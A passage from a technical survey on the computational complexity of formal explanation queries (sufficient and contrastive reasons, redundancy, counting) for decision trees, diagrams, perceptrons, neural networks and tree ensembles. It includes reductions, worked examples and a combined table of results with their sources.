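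The classes W[1], W[2] and so on lie between FPT and XP. Their definition uses a question about circuits: can we set exactly k inputs to 1 so that the circuit outputs 1? A gate is large if it has more than two inputs. W[t] contains the problems that reduce to this question for circuits of constant depth in which no path from an input to the output passes through more than t large gates. (The reduction may change the parameter, but the new value must depend only on the old one.)

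Clique is in W[1]. Its circuit has one input per vertex. For each pair of unjoined vertices, a small gate checks that at least one of their inputs is 0, and a single large AND combines the results. The hitting set problem is in W[2] because its circuit needs a large OR for each set, to check that we chose one of its elements, and a large AND to combine the results. Clique is W[1]-complete and hitting set is W[2]-hard. Researchers believe that all these classes differ, in which case neither problem is FPT.

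For decision trees, the search for a sufficient reason of k features is in XP, because one can check every set of that size. With 1,000 features, there are about eight trillion sets of five. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove that the problem is W[2]-hard with k as the parameter, so a small explanation is probably not enough to make the search fast. They build a tree from a collection of sets, much as de Colnet and Marquis do, and their reduction leaves k unchanged.

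Limiting the number of leaves with the opposite label does help. If the tree has only m such leaves, the complete reason has at most m clauses. We can go through the features once and record, for each set of clauses, the fewest features that cover it. With n features, this takes about 2ᵐ·n steps, or roughly a billion for 20 opposing leaves and 1,000 features. For a fixed number of opposing leaves, the number of steps grows only linearly with the number of features.

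### The number of layers

The vertex-cover network described earlier shows that minimum change required is NP-hard with one hidden layer. It can't show that the query is hard when the number of changes k is the parameter, because vertex cover is FPT. Barceló and colleagues therefore study whether depth affects the query's complexity when k is the parameter and the number of layers is fixed.

The theorem uses a variant of the W classes called W(Maj)[t], which is defined the same way except that every gate in the circuit is a majority gate, outputting 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. It covers restricted networks, in which each weight and bias has at most on the order of log N digits, where N is the number of neurons. This keeps the numbers polynomial in N. For restricted networks with 3t + 3 layers, counting the output layer, minimum change required is W(Maj)[t]-hard and lies in W(Maj)[3t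 + 7].

To prove hardness, they turn majority circuits into networks. If z is the sum of n binary inputs, two ReLU units compute their majority:

max(0, z − ⌊n/2⌋) − max(0, z − ⌊n/2⌋ − 1).

For n = 3, the result is 0 when z is 0 or 1, and 1 when z is 2 or 3. The weights of the next layer carry out the subtraction, so each level of gates needs only one layer of units. The instance to explain is all zeros, and changing a feature to 1 corresponds to switching on an input of the circuit.

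The number 3t + 3 comes from a preparatory step that fixes the circuit's depth. W(Maj)[t] allows circuits of any constant depth, because a path may contain many small gates besides its up to t large ones, but the theorem concerns a fixed number of layers. The proof therefore rewrites each connected group of small gates as an OR of ANDs and simulates it with two layers of majority gates. A path crosses at most t large gates and t + 1 such groups, and the construction adds an output gate, so the depth is at most t + 2(t + 1) + 1 = 3t + 3.

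The upper bound is proved by turning a network into a majority circuit. Once all the weights are scaled to integers, a ReLU unit with a value between 0 and S can be replaced by S step units, which test whether its input reaches 1, 2, and so on up to S. The restriction on the weights keeps S polynomial when the number of layers is fixed. The step units can then be converted to majority gates, and the whole translation adds four levels.

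| Layers | Hard for | Contained in |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | W(Maj)[1] | W(Maj)[10] |
| 9 | W(Maj)[2] | W(Maj)[13] |
| 33 | W(Maj)[10] | W(Maj)[37] |
| 36 | W(Maj)[11] | W(Maj)[40] |

If W(Maj)[10] is strictly smaller than W(Maj)[11], the query is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. More generally, if all the W(Maj) classes differ, the theorem implies that the query is harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for networks with 3t + 3.

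The two bounds are too far apart to compare networks of similar depth. The theorem allows the query to be equally hard with 6 layers and with 33, since W(Maj)[10] is compatible with the bounds for both. It also doesn't show whether each added layer makes a difference or whether the difficulty rises in a few large jumps. The result covers only one query and depends on the unproven assumption that the W(Maj) classes differ.

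### Explaining a random forest

A random forest is an ensemble, a collection of models that vote on the label. A sufficient reason has to guarantee the outcome of the vote, but not the vote of each tree.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, give a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease:

- Tree 1 votes "yes" if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
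- Tree 2 votes "yes" if the patient has poor circulation and weighs more than 75.
- Tree 3 tests circulation first. If it is good, the tree votes "yes" when the arteries are blocked. If it is poor, the tree votes "yes" when there is chest pain.

A patient who weighs 70 has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain. Trees 1 and 3 vote "yes" and tree 2 votes "no", so the forest predicts heart disease. The paths through trees 1 and 3 test all three symptoms, but blocked arteries and chest pain are enough to guarantee the prediction. With those two symptoms, tree 1 votes "yes", and tree 3 votes "yes" whether circulation is good or poor.

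Izza and Marques-Silva prove that deciding whether a set of features is a *subset-minimal* sufficient reason for a forest is Dᴾ-complete. Dᴾ contains problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question and require "yes" to both. The coNP question is whether the set guarantees the decision. The NP question is whether removing each feature on its own breaks that guarantee, and one counterexample per feature can certify this.

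The hardness proof translates a DNF formula with n terms into a forest. Each term becomes a tree, and n − 1 extra trees always vote 1, rather than 0 as in the CNF translation, so one true term is enough for a majority. For example, f, written as (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3 AND x4), becomes a forest with two term trees and one constant tree. The forest's subset-minimal reasons for a positive decision are the prime implicants of the formula that the instance satisfies, and recognizing a prime implicant of a DNF is Dᴾ-complete.

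One practical way to find a reason is to write the forest as a satisfiability problem. Each path through a tree becomes an implication from its tests to the tree's vote, and further constraints require some other class to win. Numerical features need only one variable for each interval between neighbouring thresholds. A subset-minimal reason is a minimal set of feature values that contradicts these constraints, and existing tools can find one.

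The experiments covered 32 datasets, with 100 trees per forest and trees of depth 3 to 8. On a laptop, the average time per explanation was under one second for all but three datasets. The slowest average was 2.78 seconds, on a dataset with 64 features and ten classes, where one explanation took 14.64 seconds. The method was faster than the sampling tool Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchor took about 14 times as long on average. This comparison covers only speed, not explanation quality.

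### Many small members or a few large ones

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, ask whether an ensemble is hard to explain because of the number, size or type of models it combines. An ensemble of neural networks is no harder to explain than a single network, since one larger network can compute all the members and their vote. Trees and perceptrons don't have this property, and for ensembles of either, checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete, finding a smallest contrastive reason becomes NP-complete, and finding a smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ2-complete.

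The Σ2 result needed a new proof. The proof for networks doesn't carry over to forests, because the translation into forests requires a DNF and the combined formula in that proof isn't one. Bassan and colleagues report a technical gap in an earlier hardness proof for DNFs and find the same gap in similar proofs, including one by Huang and colleagues from 2021. They close it with their own reduction from Shortest Implicant Core. The hardness of redundancy for MLPs doesn't depend on the earlier proofs, because the network with the paired features pⱼ and qⱼ establishes it directly.

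All these queries stay just as hard in the worst case when the ensemble members have constant size, whether they are trees, perceptrons or networks. Ordyniak and colleagues show why for queries about contrastive reasons by encoding the clique problem in a forest of trees that each test at most two features.

Take the graph with edges a–b, b–c, c–d and b–d, and let k be 3. Each vertex becomes a feature. The forest contains:

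- four copies of a tree for each of the missing edges a–c and a–d, which votes 0 if both ends are 1 and votes 1 otherwise;
- one tree for each vertex, which votes 1 if its feature is 1;
- nine trees that always vote 0.

There are 21 trees, so a positive decision needs 11 votes. The all-zeros instance gets eight votes, all from the missing-edge trees. Setting b, c and d to 1 adds three votes and reverses the decision. Selecting fewer than three vertices adds too few votes, and selecting both ends of a missing edge loses four votes. In general, k changes are enough to reverse the decision exactly when the graph has a clique of size k. Minimum change required is therefore W[1]-hard for forests when parameterized by the number of changes, even if every tree is tiny.

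Reducing the number of members has different effects on trees and perceptrons:

| Query | k decision trees | k perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial for fixed k | coNP-complete from k = 2 |
| Smallest contrastive reason | polynomial for fixed k | NP-complete from k = 2 |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete for fixed k | Σ2-complete from k = 5 |
| Completion count | polynomial for fixed k | #P-complete from k = 1 |

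A few trees are manageable because we can merge them into one, as Ordyniak and colleagues describe. We attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf gets the majority label of the leaves that its path passed through. Some paths now require two different values of the same feature, but in a tree we can cut these off. Merging the heart-disease forest gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves, of which 11 remain after pruning.

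Merging k trees with at most m leaves each gives a single tree with at most mᵏ leaves. We can then use the methods for a single tree to check sufficient reasons, find a subset-minimal one, find a smallest contrastive reason or count completions. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, but no longer Σ2-hard for fixed k. To find one, we can list the merged tree's minimal contrastive reasons and use a solver to find a smallest hitting set.

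The exponent k is probably unavoidable. The connection with clique comes from a graph that has a vertex for every leaf of every tree and an edge between two leaves of different trees if some input reaches both. Every input reaches one leaf per tree, and these leaves form a clique. Conversely, every clique with one leaf per tree comes from some input. Checking a sufficient reason means searching for such a clique that agrees with the fixed features and produces the opposite majority.

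The reverse reduction starts from a graph whose vertices are divided into k groups and asks for a clique with one vertex from each. For each pair of groups, one tree votes 1 only if the input selects exactly one vertex from each of the two groups and an edge joins them. The reduction adds enough trees that always vote 0 to ensure that the forest outputs 1 only if every pair tree votes 1. With five groups, this takes ten pair trees and nine constant ones. The number of trees depends only on k, so an FPT algorithm for forests would give one for clique. If the number of leaves per tree is also bounded, mᵏ depends only on the parameters, and the queries listed in the table as polynomial for trees become FPT for forests.

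Two perceptrons are already enough for hardness, which Bassan and colleagues prove by a reduction from subset sum. For the integers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, we can use these two perceptrons:

3x1 + 5x2 + 6x3 ≥ 8 and −3x1 − 5x2 − 6x3 ≥ −8.

If a positive decision needs both votes, the ensemble is positive only when the selected integers add up to exactly 8, as 3 and 5 do. If the target is 10 instead, no selection reaches it, so the ensemble is always negative. The empty set is therefore a sufficient reason for the all-zeros instance exactly when the subset sum problem has no solution. The proof for smallest sufficient reasons uses five perceptrons and a Σ2-complete version of subset sum, where the task is to select integers from one list so that no selection from a second list brings the total to the target.

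These proofs need large numbers, as the one for redundant features did. If the weights are small integers and the number of perceptrons is fixed, we can tabulate in polynomial time all the combinations of totals that the open features can produce. The table may still be too big to use. With two perceptrons, 1,000 features and weights between −127 and 127, there can be about 16 billion pairs of totals.

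Bassan and colleagues conclude that in practice a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. This is good advice for very small ensembles, since three trees with 100 leaves each merge into one tree with at most a million leaves. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, the bound is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ leaves, yet Izza and Marques-Silva's solver usually explained forests of that size in under a second. A small number of trees therefore guarantees easy cases, but a large number doesn't mean that a particular forest is hard to explain.

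### Rules and branching

Ordyniak and colleagues also analyse decision lists and decision sets. A decision set has unordered rules that all give the same label, and a default label for inputs that match no rule. Their paper extends a 2024 conference version. It appeared in November 2025 as Part I, when Part II, on decision diagrams, was still unpublished. An earlier study by Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider (2023) instead considered explanations derived from a sample of a black-box model's decisions.

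The following restrictions make it tractable to find a smallest reason of each kind:

| Model | Sufficient reason | Contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | few leaves with one of the two labels | none needed |
| Forest | few trees, each with few such leaves | a fixed number of trees |
| Decision set or list | few rules | few rules, or short rules and a small explanation |
| Ensemble of sets or lists | few members with few rules each | the same, or a fixed number of members with short rules and a small explanation |

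Requiring every tree in a forest to test the features in the same order changes none of these results.

Most of the entries for sufficient reasons follow from one general theorem about circuits. It applies when deleting a few gates from a circuit leaves a tree. In a decision list with few rules, for example, deleting the gates for the rules leaves mostly separate wires, one for each feature. Ordyniak and colleagues express each query as a logical formula of constant length, and a known algorithm then finds a smallest solution. They extend the usual logic with counting so that it can describe a majority vote. The theorem shows that the problems are FPT, but the general algorithm's running time grows too steeply with the parameters to be practical. The structural measure the algorithm uses can also grow exponentially with the number of rules.

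A much simpler algorithm finds contrastive reasons for decision lists. It chooses a target rule with the opposite label and changes the features needed to satisfy it. If an earlier rule still fires, the algorithm changes one of that rule's features to stop it from firing. It may not undo a previous change or change a feature that the target rule tests. It tries each remaining possibility and abandons a branch after k changes.

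The hollyhock list for f has four rules: output 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1; otherwise 0 if x1 is 0; otherwise 1 if x3 and x4 are both 1; otherwise 0. On (1,1,1,1), the first rule fires, so the targets are rules 2 and 4:

| Target | Features changed | Earlier rule that fires | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | x1 | none | return {1} |
| Rule 4 | none | rule 1 | change x1 or x2 |
| Rule 4 | x1 | rule 2 | dead end |
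| Rule 4 | x2 | rule 3 | change x3 or x4 |
| Rule 4 | x2, x3 | none | return {2,3} |
| Rule 4 | x2, x4 | none | return {2,4} |

The smallest contrastive reason is {1}. If every rule has at most *a* conditions, each step has at most *a* options, so *k* changes give at most *aᵏ* branches per target. With three conditions per rule and five changes, this is 243 branches, however many features the list uses. If rules can be long, a single step may have hundreds of options, and the problem is W[2]-hard when parameterized by explanation size alone.

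For an ensemble of lists, the algorithm first chooses which rule fires in each list so that the opposite label wins the vote, and then branches as before. With s lists of m rules each, there are mˢ choices to try. Unless FPT = W[1], s can't be removed from the exponent, even when s is part of the parameter and no rule has more than two conditions.

Limiting rule length and explanation size doesn't make sufficient reasons easy to find. Even for decision lists with at most three conditions per rule, it is hard to tell whether the empty set, an explanation of size zero, is a sufficient reason. For a contrastive reason, however, the branching algorithm can build the changed input one feature at a time.

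## Queries about all inputs, or only realistic ones

The queries so far concern one instance, and any guarantee must hold for every way of filling in the open features. A global query concerns the classifier's behaviour on all instances. An aligned query concerns one instance but covers only completions that would occur in practice. Both changes move queries between complexity classes, sometimes in unexpected directions.

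### One minimal reason for the whole classifier

Bassan and colleagues call a set S a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for every instance. Any two inputs that agree on S then get the same label, so the classifier does not depend on the other features. For f, the only global sufficient reason is the set of all four features.

A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a classifier has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. To see why, suppose S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs x and y agree on the features that S and T share. Let w be the input with x's values on S and y's values everywhere else.

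1. On S, w agrees with x, so w and x get the same label.
2. On T, w agrees with y, because x and y have the same values on the shared features and the rest of T comes from y. So w and y get the same label.

Therefore x and y get the same label, so the shared features are a global sufficient reason by themselves. Two different minimal reasons can't exist, because their overlap would be a smaller sufficient reason.

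This reason contains exactly the features that are necessary for at least one instance. If changing a feature alone reverses some decision, every global reason must include it; otherwise, the feature is globally redundant. Locally, a feature can be neither necessary nor redundant, as features 2, 3 and 4 are at (1,1,1,1).

A global contrastive reason is a set of features such that, for every input, some change to those features reverses the decision. A function can have more than one minimal set of this kind, as f does with {1,2} and {1,3,4}.

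### Local and global queries compared

Since there is only one minimal global reason, it is also the smallest, and the deletion algorithm finds it regardless of the order in which it considers the features. Each cell below lists the local complexity, then the global complexity.

| Query | Decision trees | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
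| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | Σ2-complete / coNP-complete |
| Necessity | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |
| Redundancy | P / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π2-complete / coNP-complete |
| Completion count | P / P | #P-complete / #P-complete | #P-complete / #P-complete |

To check whether a set of features is a global reason for a tree, we compare every 0-leaf with every 1-leaf. For each pair, the set must contain a feature on which the two paths require different values. In the tree for f, the 0-leaf at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 and the 1-leaf at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 differ only at x3, so feature 3 must be in the set. Finding the smallest global reason is again a hitting-set problem, but it is trivial because the minimal global reason is unique. Once we drop every set of differing features that contains another such set, only single-feature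 sets remain, since otherwise there would be several minimal hitting sets.

For FBDDs, where local redundancy is coNP-complete, Bassan and colleagues state the same global results as for trees. However, their algorithms treat each leaf as the end of one path, and in a diagram with shared nodes a leaf can end exponentially many paths. A feature is globally redundant when the diagrams for its two values compute the same function. A well-known randomized algorithm tests this in polynomial time by running the counting pass with random numbers in place of the probabilities 1/2. No deterministic polynomial-time algorithm is known. We can find the smallest global reason of an FBDD with n such tests, so finding it is still easier than finding a smallest local reason, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

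For MLPs, the global problem drops to coNP because a "no" answer has a short certificate. To show that no global reason has at most k features, we list k + 1 features and, for each, an instance whose label changes when only that feature changes. We can find the smallest global reason with n calls to a neural network verifier.

For perceptrons, the global problem is harder. A local query fixes the instance, so we know what each feature contributes, but answering a global query requires considering every sum that some instance can produce. The hardness proof reuses the subset-sum perceptron from the section on redundancy. The global reason includes the extra feature with weight 1/2 exactly when some of the integers add up to the target. The smallest global reason always consists of the features with the largest weights in absolute value, but it is hard to determine how many of them it needs.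 If the weights are small integers, tabulating the possible totals solves this in polynomial time.

Bassan and colleagues see this as support for Christoph Molnar's view that a linear model's weights help interpret single decisions but perhaps not the model's overall behaviour. Hidden layers make local sufficiency and redundancy queries harder, but not the global versions.

The opposite is true of necessity for MLPs. A feature is globally necessary if changing it reverses the decision on every input. In a network that computes ψ AND t, changing t reverses the output on every input if and only if the formula ψ is always true, so testing global necessity is coNP-complete. In a perceptron, a feature can be globally necessary only if it determines the output by itself, and this is easy to check.

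The global completion count is the share of cases in which the label stays the same when we draw an instance at random and then redraw the features outside S. For f with S empty, 5² + 11² = 146 of the 256 pairs of instances have matching labels. Conversely, we can recover the two label counts, 5 and 11, from 146. The hardness proof for perceptrons uses this calculation and adds a feature to determine which count belongs to which label.

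For FBDDs with shared nodes, this count is #P-hard too, contrary to the published table. We can join two diagrams g and h below a new root that tests a feature t. Redrawing only t reveals how often g and h agree, which lets us calculate how often both output 1. That number can count a formula's satisfying assignments. If every occurrence of a variable has its own feature, g can output 1 exactly when each clause contains a true literal, and h exactly when all occurrences of the same variable have the same value.

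### Global reasons that hold on average

Exact global reasons are often too long to be informative, because they can leave out only features that never matter. *Unifying Formal Explanations* therefore studies global δ-sufficient reasons. We draw an instance from a distribution, keep its values on S and redraw the rest. The label must stay the same with probability at least δ. For f with uniformly random features, the probabilities include:

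| Features kept | Probability of the same label |
|---|---|
| none | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.78 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.91 |
| all | 1 |

With δ = 0.8, both {1,2} and {1,3,4} are minimal, so the minimal global reason is no longer unique. Some classifiers have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal global reasons of this kind.

The function v that assigns each set its probability is called a value function. Three properties of v determine which algorithms work:

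- *Monotone*: adding a feature never lowers v.
- *Supermodular*: adding a feature raises v by at least as much when the set is already larger.
- *Submodular*: adding a feature raises v by at most as much when the set is already larger.

The global value function is monotone for every distribution. Among inputs that agree on S, let p be the share labelled 1. Two random inputs from this group have the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature to S splits the group into smaller ones whose shares average to p, and because squaring is convex, the average probability can't fall. The probability for a single instance can fall, as it did for (1,1,0,0) earlier, but gains on other inputs make up for such losses in the global average.

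If the features are independent, v is also supermodular. For f, adding feature 2 to the sets ∅, {1}, {1,3} and {1,3,4} raises v by 0.07, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.19. In a standard decomposition, v(S) is v(∅) plus a non-negative amount for each group of features that lies entirely within S. A new feature completes more groups when S is larger, so it raises v by more. For contrastive reasons, v is the probability that the label changes when we redraw the features in S. This v is the sum of the amounts for all groups with at least one feature in S, so it is submodular because a new feature adds less when S already contains a feature from most groups.

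Monotonicity is enough for the deletion algorithm to find a subset-minimal global reason, as long as we can compute v. For decision trees with independent features, we can compute v from pairs of leaves. For any model we can evaluate quickly, including neural networks, we can compute it from pairs of data points if we use a fixed dataset in place of the distribution. The corresponding local problems are NP-hard for decision trees even with uniform features, and for neural networks and tree ensembles even with a fixed dataset.

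The result for datasets has a weakness, because the definition compares an instance only with data points that share its values on S. If every row has a unique customer number, that number alone is a perfect global sufficient reason, even if the model ignores it.

Finding a *smallest* global reason requires more than monotonicity. *Unifying Formal Explanations* uses a greedy algorithm that starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises v most. For contrastive reasons, submodularity guarantees a result within a factor of order ln |D| of the smallest, where |D| is the number of data points. For sufficient reasons, the bound also depends on how much a feature's contribution can grow as the set grows. This matters for functions like parity, where no feature raises v until all the others are in the set, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing which feature to add. For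 local reasons, no bounded factor is possible unless P = NP.

Both guarantees assume a fixed dataset and independent features, but these assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If n binary features all vary in a dataset and are exactly independent, every combination of their values must occur, so the dataset has at least 2ⁿ points. A factor of order ln |D| is then at least of order n, which is no better than the factor achieved by returning all the features.

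### Ignoring inputs that don't occur

A local sufficient reason can fail because of a completion that would never occur in practice. *Hard to Explain* gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of zeros from images of ones. Some completions of a partial image may look like another digit or a cat, and one such completion can disqualify an explanation that works for all real zeros and ones.

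The paper adds a second classifier π, the context indicator, which outputs 1 on realistic inputs. An aligned sufficient reason must preserve the decision only on completions that π accepts. An aligned contrastive reason must allow a change that reverses the decision and produces an input that π accepts. Aligned completion counts include only completions that π accepts.

Suppose that x3 and x4 are always equal in real plants. Then {1,3} is a sufficient reason for (1,1,1,1), because x3 = 1 implies x4 = 1. The set {2,3} is no longer contrastive, since changing x2 and x3 gives the unrealistic input (1,0,0,1). The minimal contrastive reasons are now {1} and {2,3,4}, and the minimal sufficient reasons are {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. The sets {1,3} and {1,4} cover the same realistic inputs.

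Under this restriction, global reasons also need not be unique. Among these realistic inputs, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} are both minimal sets that determine the label of f. The earlier proof of uniqueness fails because the mixed input w may be unrealistic.

*Hard to Explain* proves that an aligned query is at least as hard as the same query about the context indicator. Suppose we want to explain why a model g is positive on x. We use a trivial classifier that outputs 1 only on x, and take NOT g as the context indicator. A completion then reverses the trivial decision and counts as realistic exactly when g outputs 0 on it. If the context indicator is an MLP, several easy queries therefore become hard:

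| Query | FBDD alone | FBDD with MLP indicator | Perceptron alone | Perceptron with MLP indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ2-complete | P | Σ2-complete |
| Completion count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Testing whether a binary feature is necessary stays easy, because we only have to change it and run both models.

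A simpler context indicator doesn't always help. Minimum change required is NP-complete even when the classifier and the context indicator π are both perceptrons. The reduction uses the two perceptrons that encoded subset sum in the discussion of ensembles, one as the classifier and the other as π. Reversing the decision on the all-zeros instance then requires selecting integers that add up to exactly the target.

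The paper calls a model class self-aligned if we can efficiently merge a classifier f and a context indicator π from that class into one model of the class that gives the same explanations. The merged model is f OR NOT π for a positive decision and f AND π for a negative one. MLPs can compute both, and so can trees if we attach copies of one tree to the leaves of the other. Perceptrons are not self-aligned unless P = NP.

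FBDDs are not self-aligned either unless P = NP, though *Hard to Explain* includes them among the self-aligned classes. Its construction removes repeated tests path by path, which is efficient only for trees. When nodes are shared, the classifier can check the clauses of a formula while π checks that the occurrences of each variable agree, which makes the minimum-change-required query NP-complete.

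### Rules and lists instead of a second model

People can also describe realistic inputs with logical rules, such as "nobody under 16 has a driving licence". *Hard to Explain* mentions that Cooper and colleagues analysed sufficient reasons under logical constraints, including their complexity. Even a classifier that just outputs the feature t becomes hard to explain under arbitrary rules. If the rule is "t or φ", where φ is any formula without t, then the empty set is a sufficient reason for an instance with t = 1 exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

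If each rule is a clause with at most two features, checking a sufficient reason stays easy for decision trees. For each leaf with the opposite label, we check whether some input reaches it, agrees with the fixed features and obeys the rules. Each check is a satisfiability problem with at most two literals per clause, which can be solved in linear time.

For perceptrons, such rules are enough to make checking a sufficient reason coNP-complete. Let each feature represent a vertex of a graph, with a rule for each edge that its two endpoints can't both be 1. Take a perceptron that outputs 1 exactly when at least k features are 1. For the all-zeros instance, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the graph has no set of k vertices in which no two share an edge. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete.

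If the realistic inputs are instead an explicit list, we can check a sufficient reason for any model by running the model on every entry. The nearest entry with the opposite label gives the smallest contrastive reason. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard because it is a hitting-set problem, but for MLPs it is easier than the unrestricted version, which is Σ2-complete. A sufficient reason guarantees the label only for the listed inputs, so a realistic input missing from the list could still get the opposite label.

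## How the separate results form one table

Barceló and colleagues published a table of twelve entries, covering four queries and three model classes. Bassan and colleagues added necessity and redundancy for the same classes, and other papers added tree ensembles and the remaining queries. These results fit into one table because they all cover binary features and two labels. The combined table's oldest entries come from *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), in which Darwiche and Marquis compared how quickly standard questions about Boolean functions can be answered using different representations. One entry for trees comes from a 2020 paper by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva.

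Each entry gives the complexity class and the earliest source found for it. If a source is marked "via", the entry follows from a construction or an observation in that paper, but the paper's own result is weaker or covers a related model.

| Query | Decision tree | FBDD | Perceptron | MLP | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P; Darwiche and Marquis 2002 | P; Darwiche and Marquis 2002 | P; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | coNP-complete; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | coNP-complete; Bassan, Amir and colleagues 2025 |
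| Find a subset-minimal reason | P; Izza and colleagues 2020 | P; Huang and colleagues 2021 | P; Marques-Silva and colleagues 2020 | NP-hard; via Audemard and colleagues 2021 | NP-hard; Audemard and colleagues 2021 |
| Find a smallest reason | NP-complete; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | NP-complete; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | P; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | Σ2-complete; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | Σ2-complete; Bassan, Amir and colleagues 2025 |
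| Minimum change required | P; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | P; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | P; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | NP-complete; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | NP-complete; Bassan, Amir and colleagues 2025 |
| Necessity | P; Darwiche and Hirth 2020 | P; Darwiche and Hirth 2020 | P; Bassan and colleagues 2024 | P; Bassan and colleagues 2024 | P; Capdevielle and Cifuentes 2025 |
| Redundancy | P; Huang and colleagues 2021 | coNP-complete; Huang and colleagues 2022 | coNP-complete; Bassan and colleagues 2024 | Π2-complete; via Huang and colleagues 2021 | Π2-complete; via Huang and colleagues 2021 |
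| Completion count | P; Darwiche and Marquis 2002 | P; Darwiche and Marquis 2002 | #P-complete; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | #P-complete; Barceló and colleagues 2020 | #P-complete; via Audemard and colleagues 2021 |
| Complete reason | P; Darwiche and Hirth 2020 | P; Darwiche and Hirth 2020 | P; no paper found, but follows from the weights | NP-hard; via de Colnet and Marquis 2023 | NP-hard; via de Colnet and Marquis 2023 |

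The rows for smallest reasons and minimum change cover the yes/no versions with a size limit k. Entries are marked "NP-hard" rather than "NP-complete" where the output is an explanation instead of a yes or no.

The columns for trees and FBDDs differ only in the redundancy row, and the columns for MLPs and tree ensembles are identical. In the six rows with yes/no or counting queries, the MLP entries are upper bounds for every model that we can evaluate in polynomial time, because checking a certificate only requires running the model. Tree ensembles reach these bounds because small forests can express any CNF or DNF formula.

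### Entries that combine several papers

The exact classes for tree ensembles come mostly from the 2025 paper, but some of the hardness results are older. The reduction by Audemard and colleagues for minimal reasons in effect tests whether the empty set is a sufficient reason, so it already shows that checking sufficient reasons is coNP-hard for forests. For counting, they claim only NP-hardness. But their translation from CNF to forests preserves the function, so the forest has as many positive instances as the formula has satisfying assignments, and counting those is #P-complete.

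For redundancy in forests, we can combine two results from 2021: Huang, Izza and colleagues' hardness proof for DNF formulas, and Izza and Marques-Silva's translation of DNFs into forests. To avoid depending on a proof that may have a gap, we can also write the earlier network with the paired features pⱼ and qⱼ as a DNF. Suppose ψ is itself a DNF, which leaves the underlying problem Σ2-complete. The terms are then:

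- pⱼ AND qⱼ, for each pair;
- t AND each term of ψ, with xⱼ replaced by pⱼ and NOT xⱼ by qⱼ;
- NOT t AND y, for each variable y.

This drops the requirement that exactly one feature in each pair is 1, which is unnecessary because changing a pⱼ or qⱼ from 0 to 1 can only make more terms true. The target feature t is again relevant to the all-ones instance exactly when some setting of the x variables makes ψ true for all values of the y variables.

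For MLPs and forests, the complete reason may also be too large to write down. One example is a classifier with n ordinary variables and one switch variable for each possible clause of three literals over them. It outputs 1 when the ordinary variables violate at least one clause whose switch is on. This classifier is a DNF with a number of terms proportional to n³, so it has a small MLP and a small forest. In the all-ones instance, fixing the switches of a set of clauses guarantees the output exactly when those clauses cannot all be satisfied at once. A circuit for the complete reason could therefore test whether any formula made of these clauses is satisfiable. If such circuits had polynomial size for every n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, by a theorem of Karp and Lipton.

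### Where the entries came from

Barceló and colleagues say that only two of their twelve entries needed new work, those for the smallest sufficient reason in FBDDs and in MLPs. They describe the other proofs as relatively routine, either already known or based on known techniques.

The conference's published reviews of the paper by Barceló and colleagues take a similar view. One reviewer thought that several results were folklore, meaning that specialists already knew them, but found it useful to have them carefully formulated. This reviewer considered the parameterized results, including the one about network depth, the most novel part. Another asked for a clearer separation between new and routine proofs, and pointed out that the 2002 map already gave polynomial-time results for checking and counting in FBDDs. The published version credits the map for both. The map cites earlier work,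 so these two results are older than their date in the table.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche's 2018 algorithm for minimum change worked on ordered diagrams. Extending it to FBDDs also covered decision trees, which may test features in different orders on different branches.

Barceló and colleagues left the row for subset-minimal reasons out of their 2020 table for lack of space. The results in that row come largely from Marques-Silva and his co-authors, who approached explanation through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. Darwiche and his co-authors started from prime implicants. According to Marques-Silva's survey, the two approaches are equivalent, but abduction extends more easily to classifiers with non-Boolean features and to models that predict numbers.

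Bassan and colleagues highlight the new entries in their table in blue and give the sources of the others in their appendices. Three of the 15 entries for local queries are new: necessity for perceptrons and for MLPs, and redundancy for perceptrons. All 15 entries for global queries are new.

Two of the paper's credits can mislead readers tracing results to their sources. The appendix on redundancy credits Huang and colleagues with the result for the smallest sufficient reason in MLPs. This credit seems to have been meant for the redundancy result, since the preceding appendix credits the smallest-reason result to Barceló and colleagues. The paper also credits the necessity result for FBDDs to Huang, Cooper and colleagues, although Darwiche and Hirth had already given a linear-time test for a wider class of circuits.

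### Different names for the same thing

| Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|
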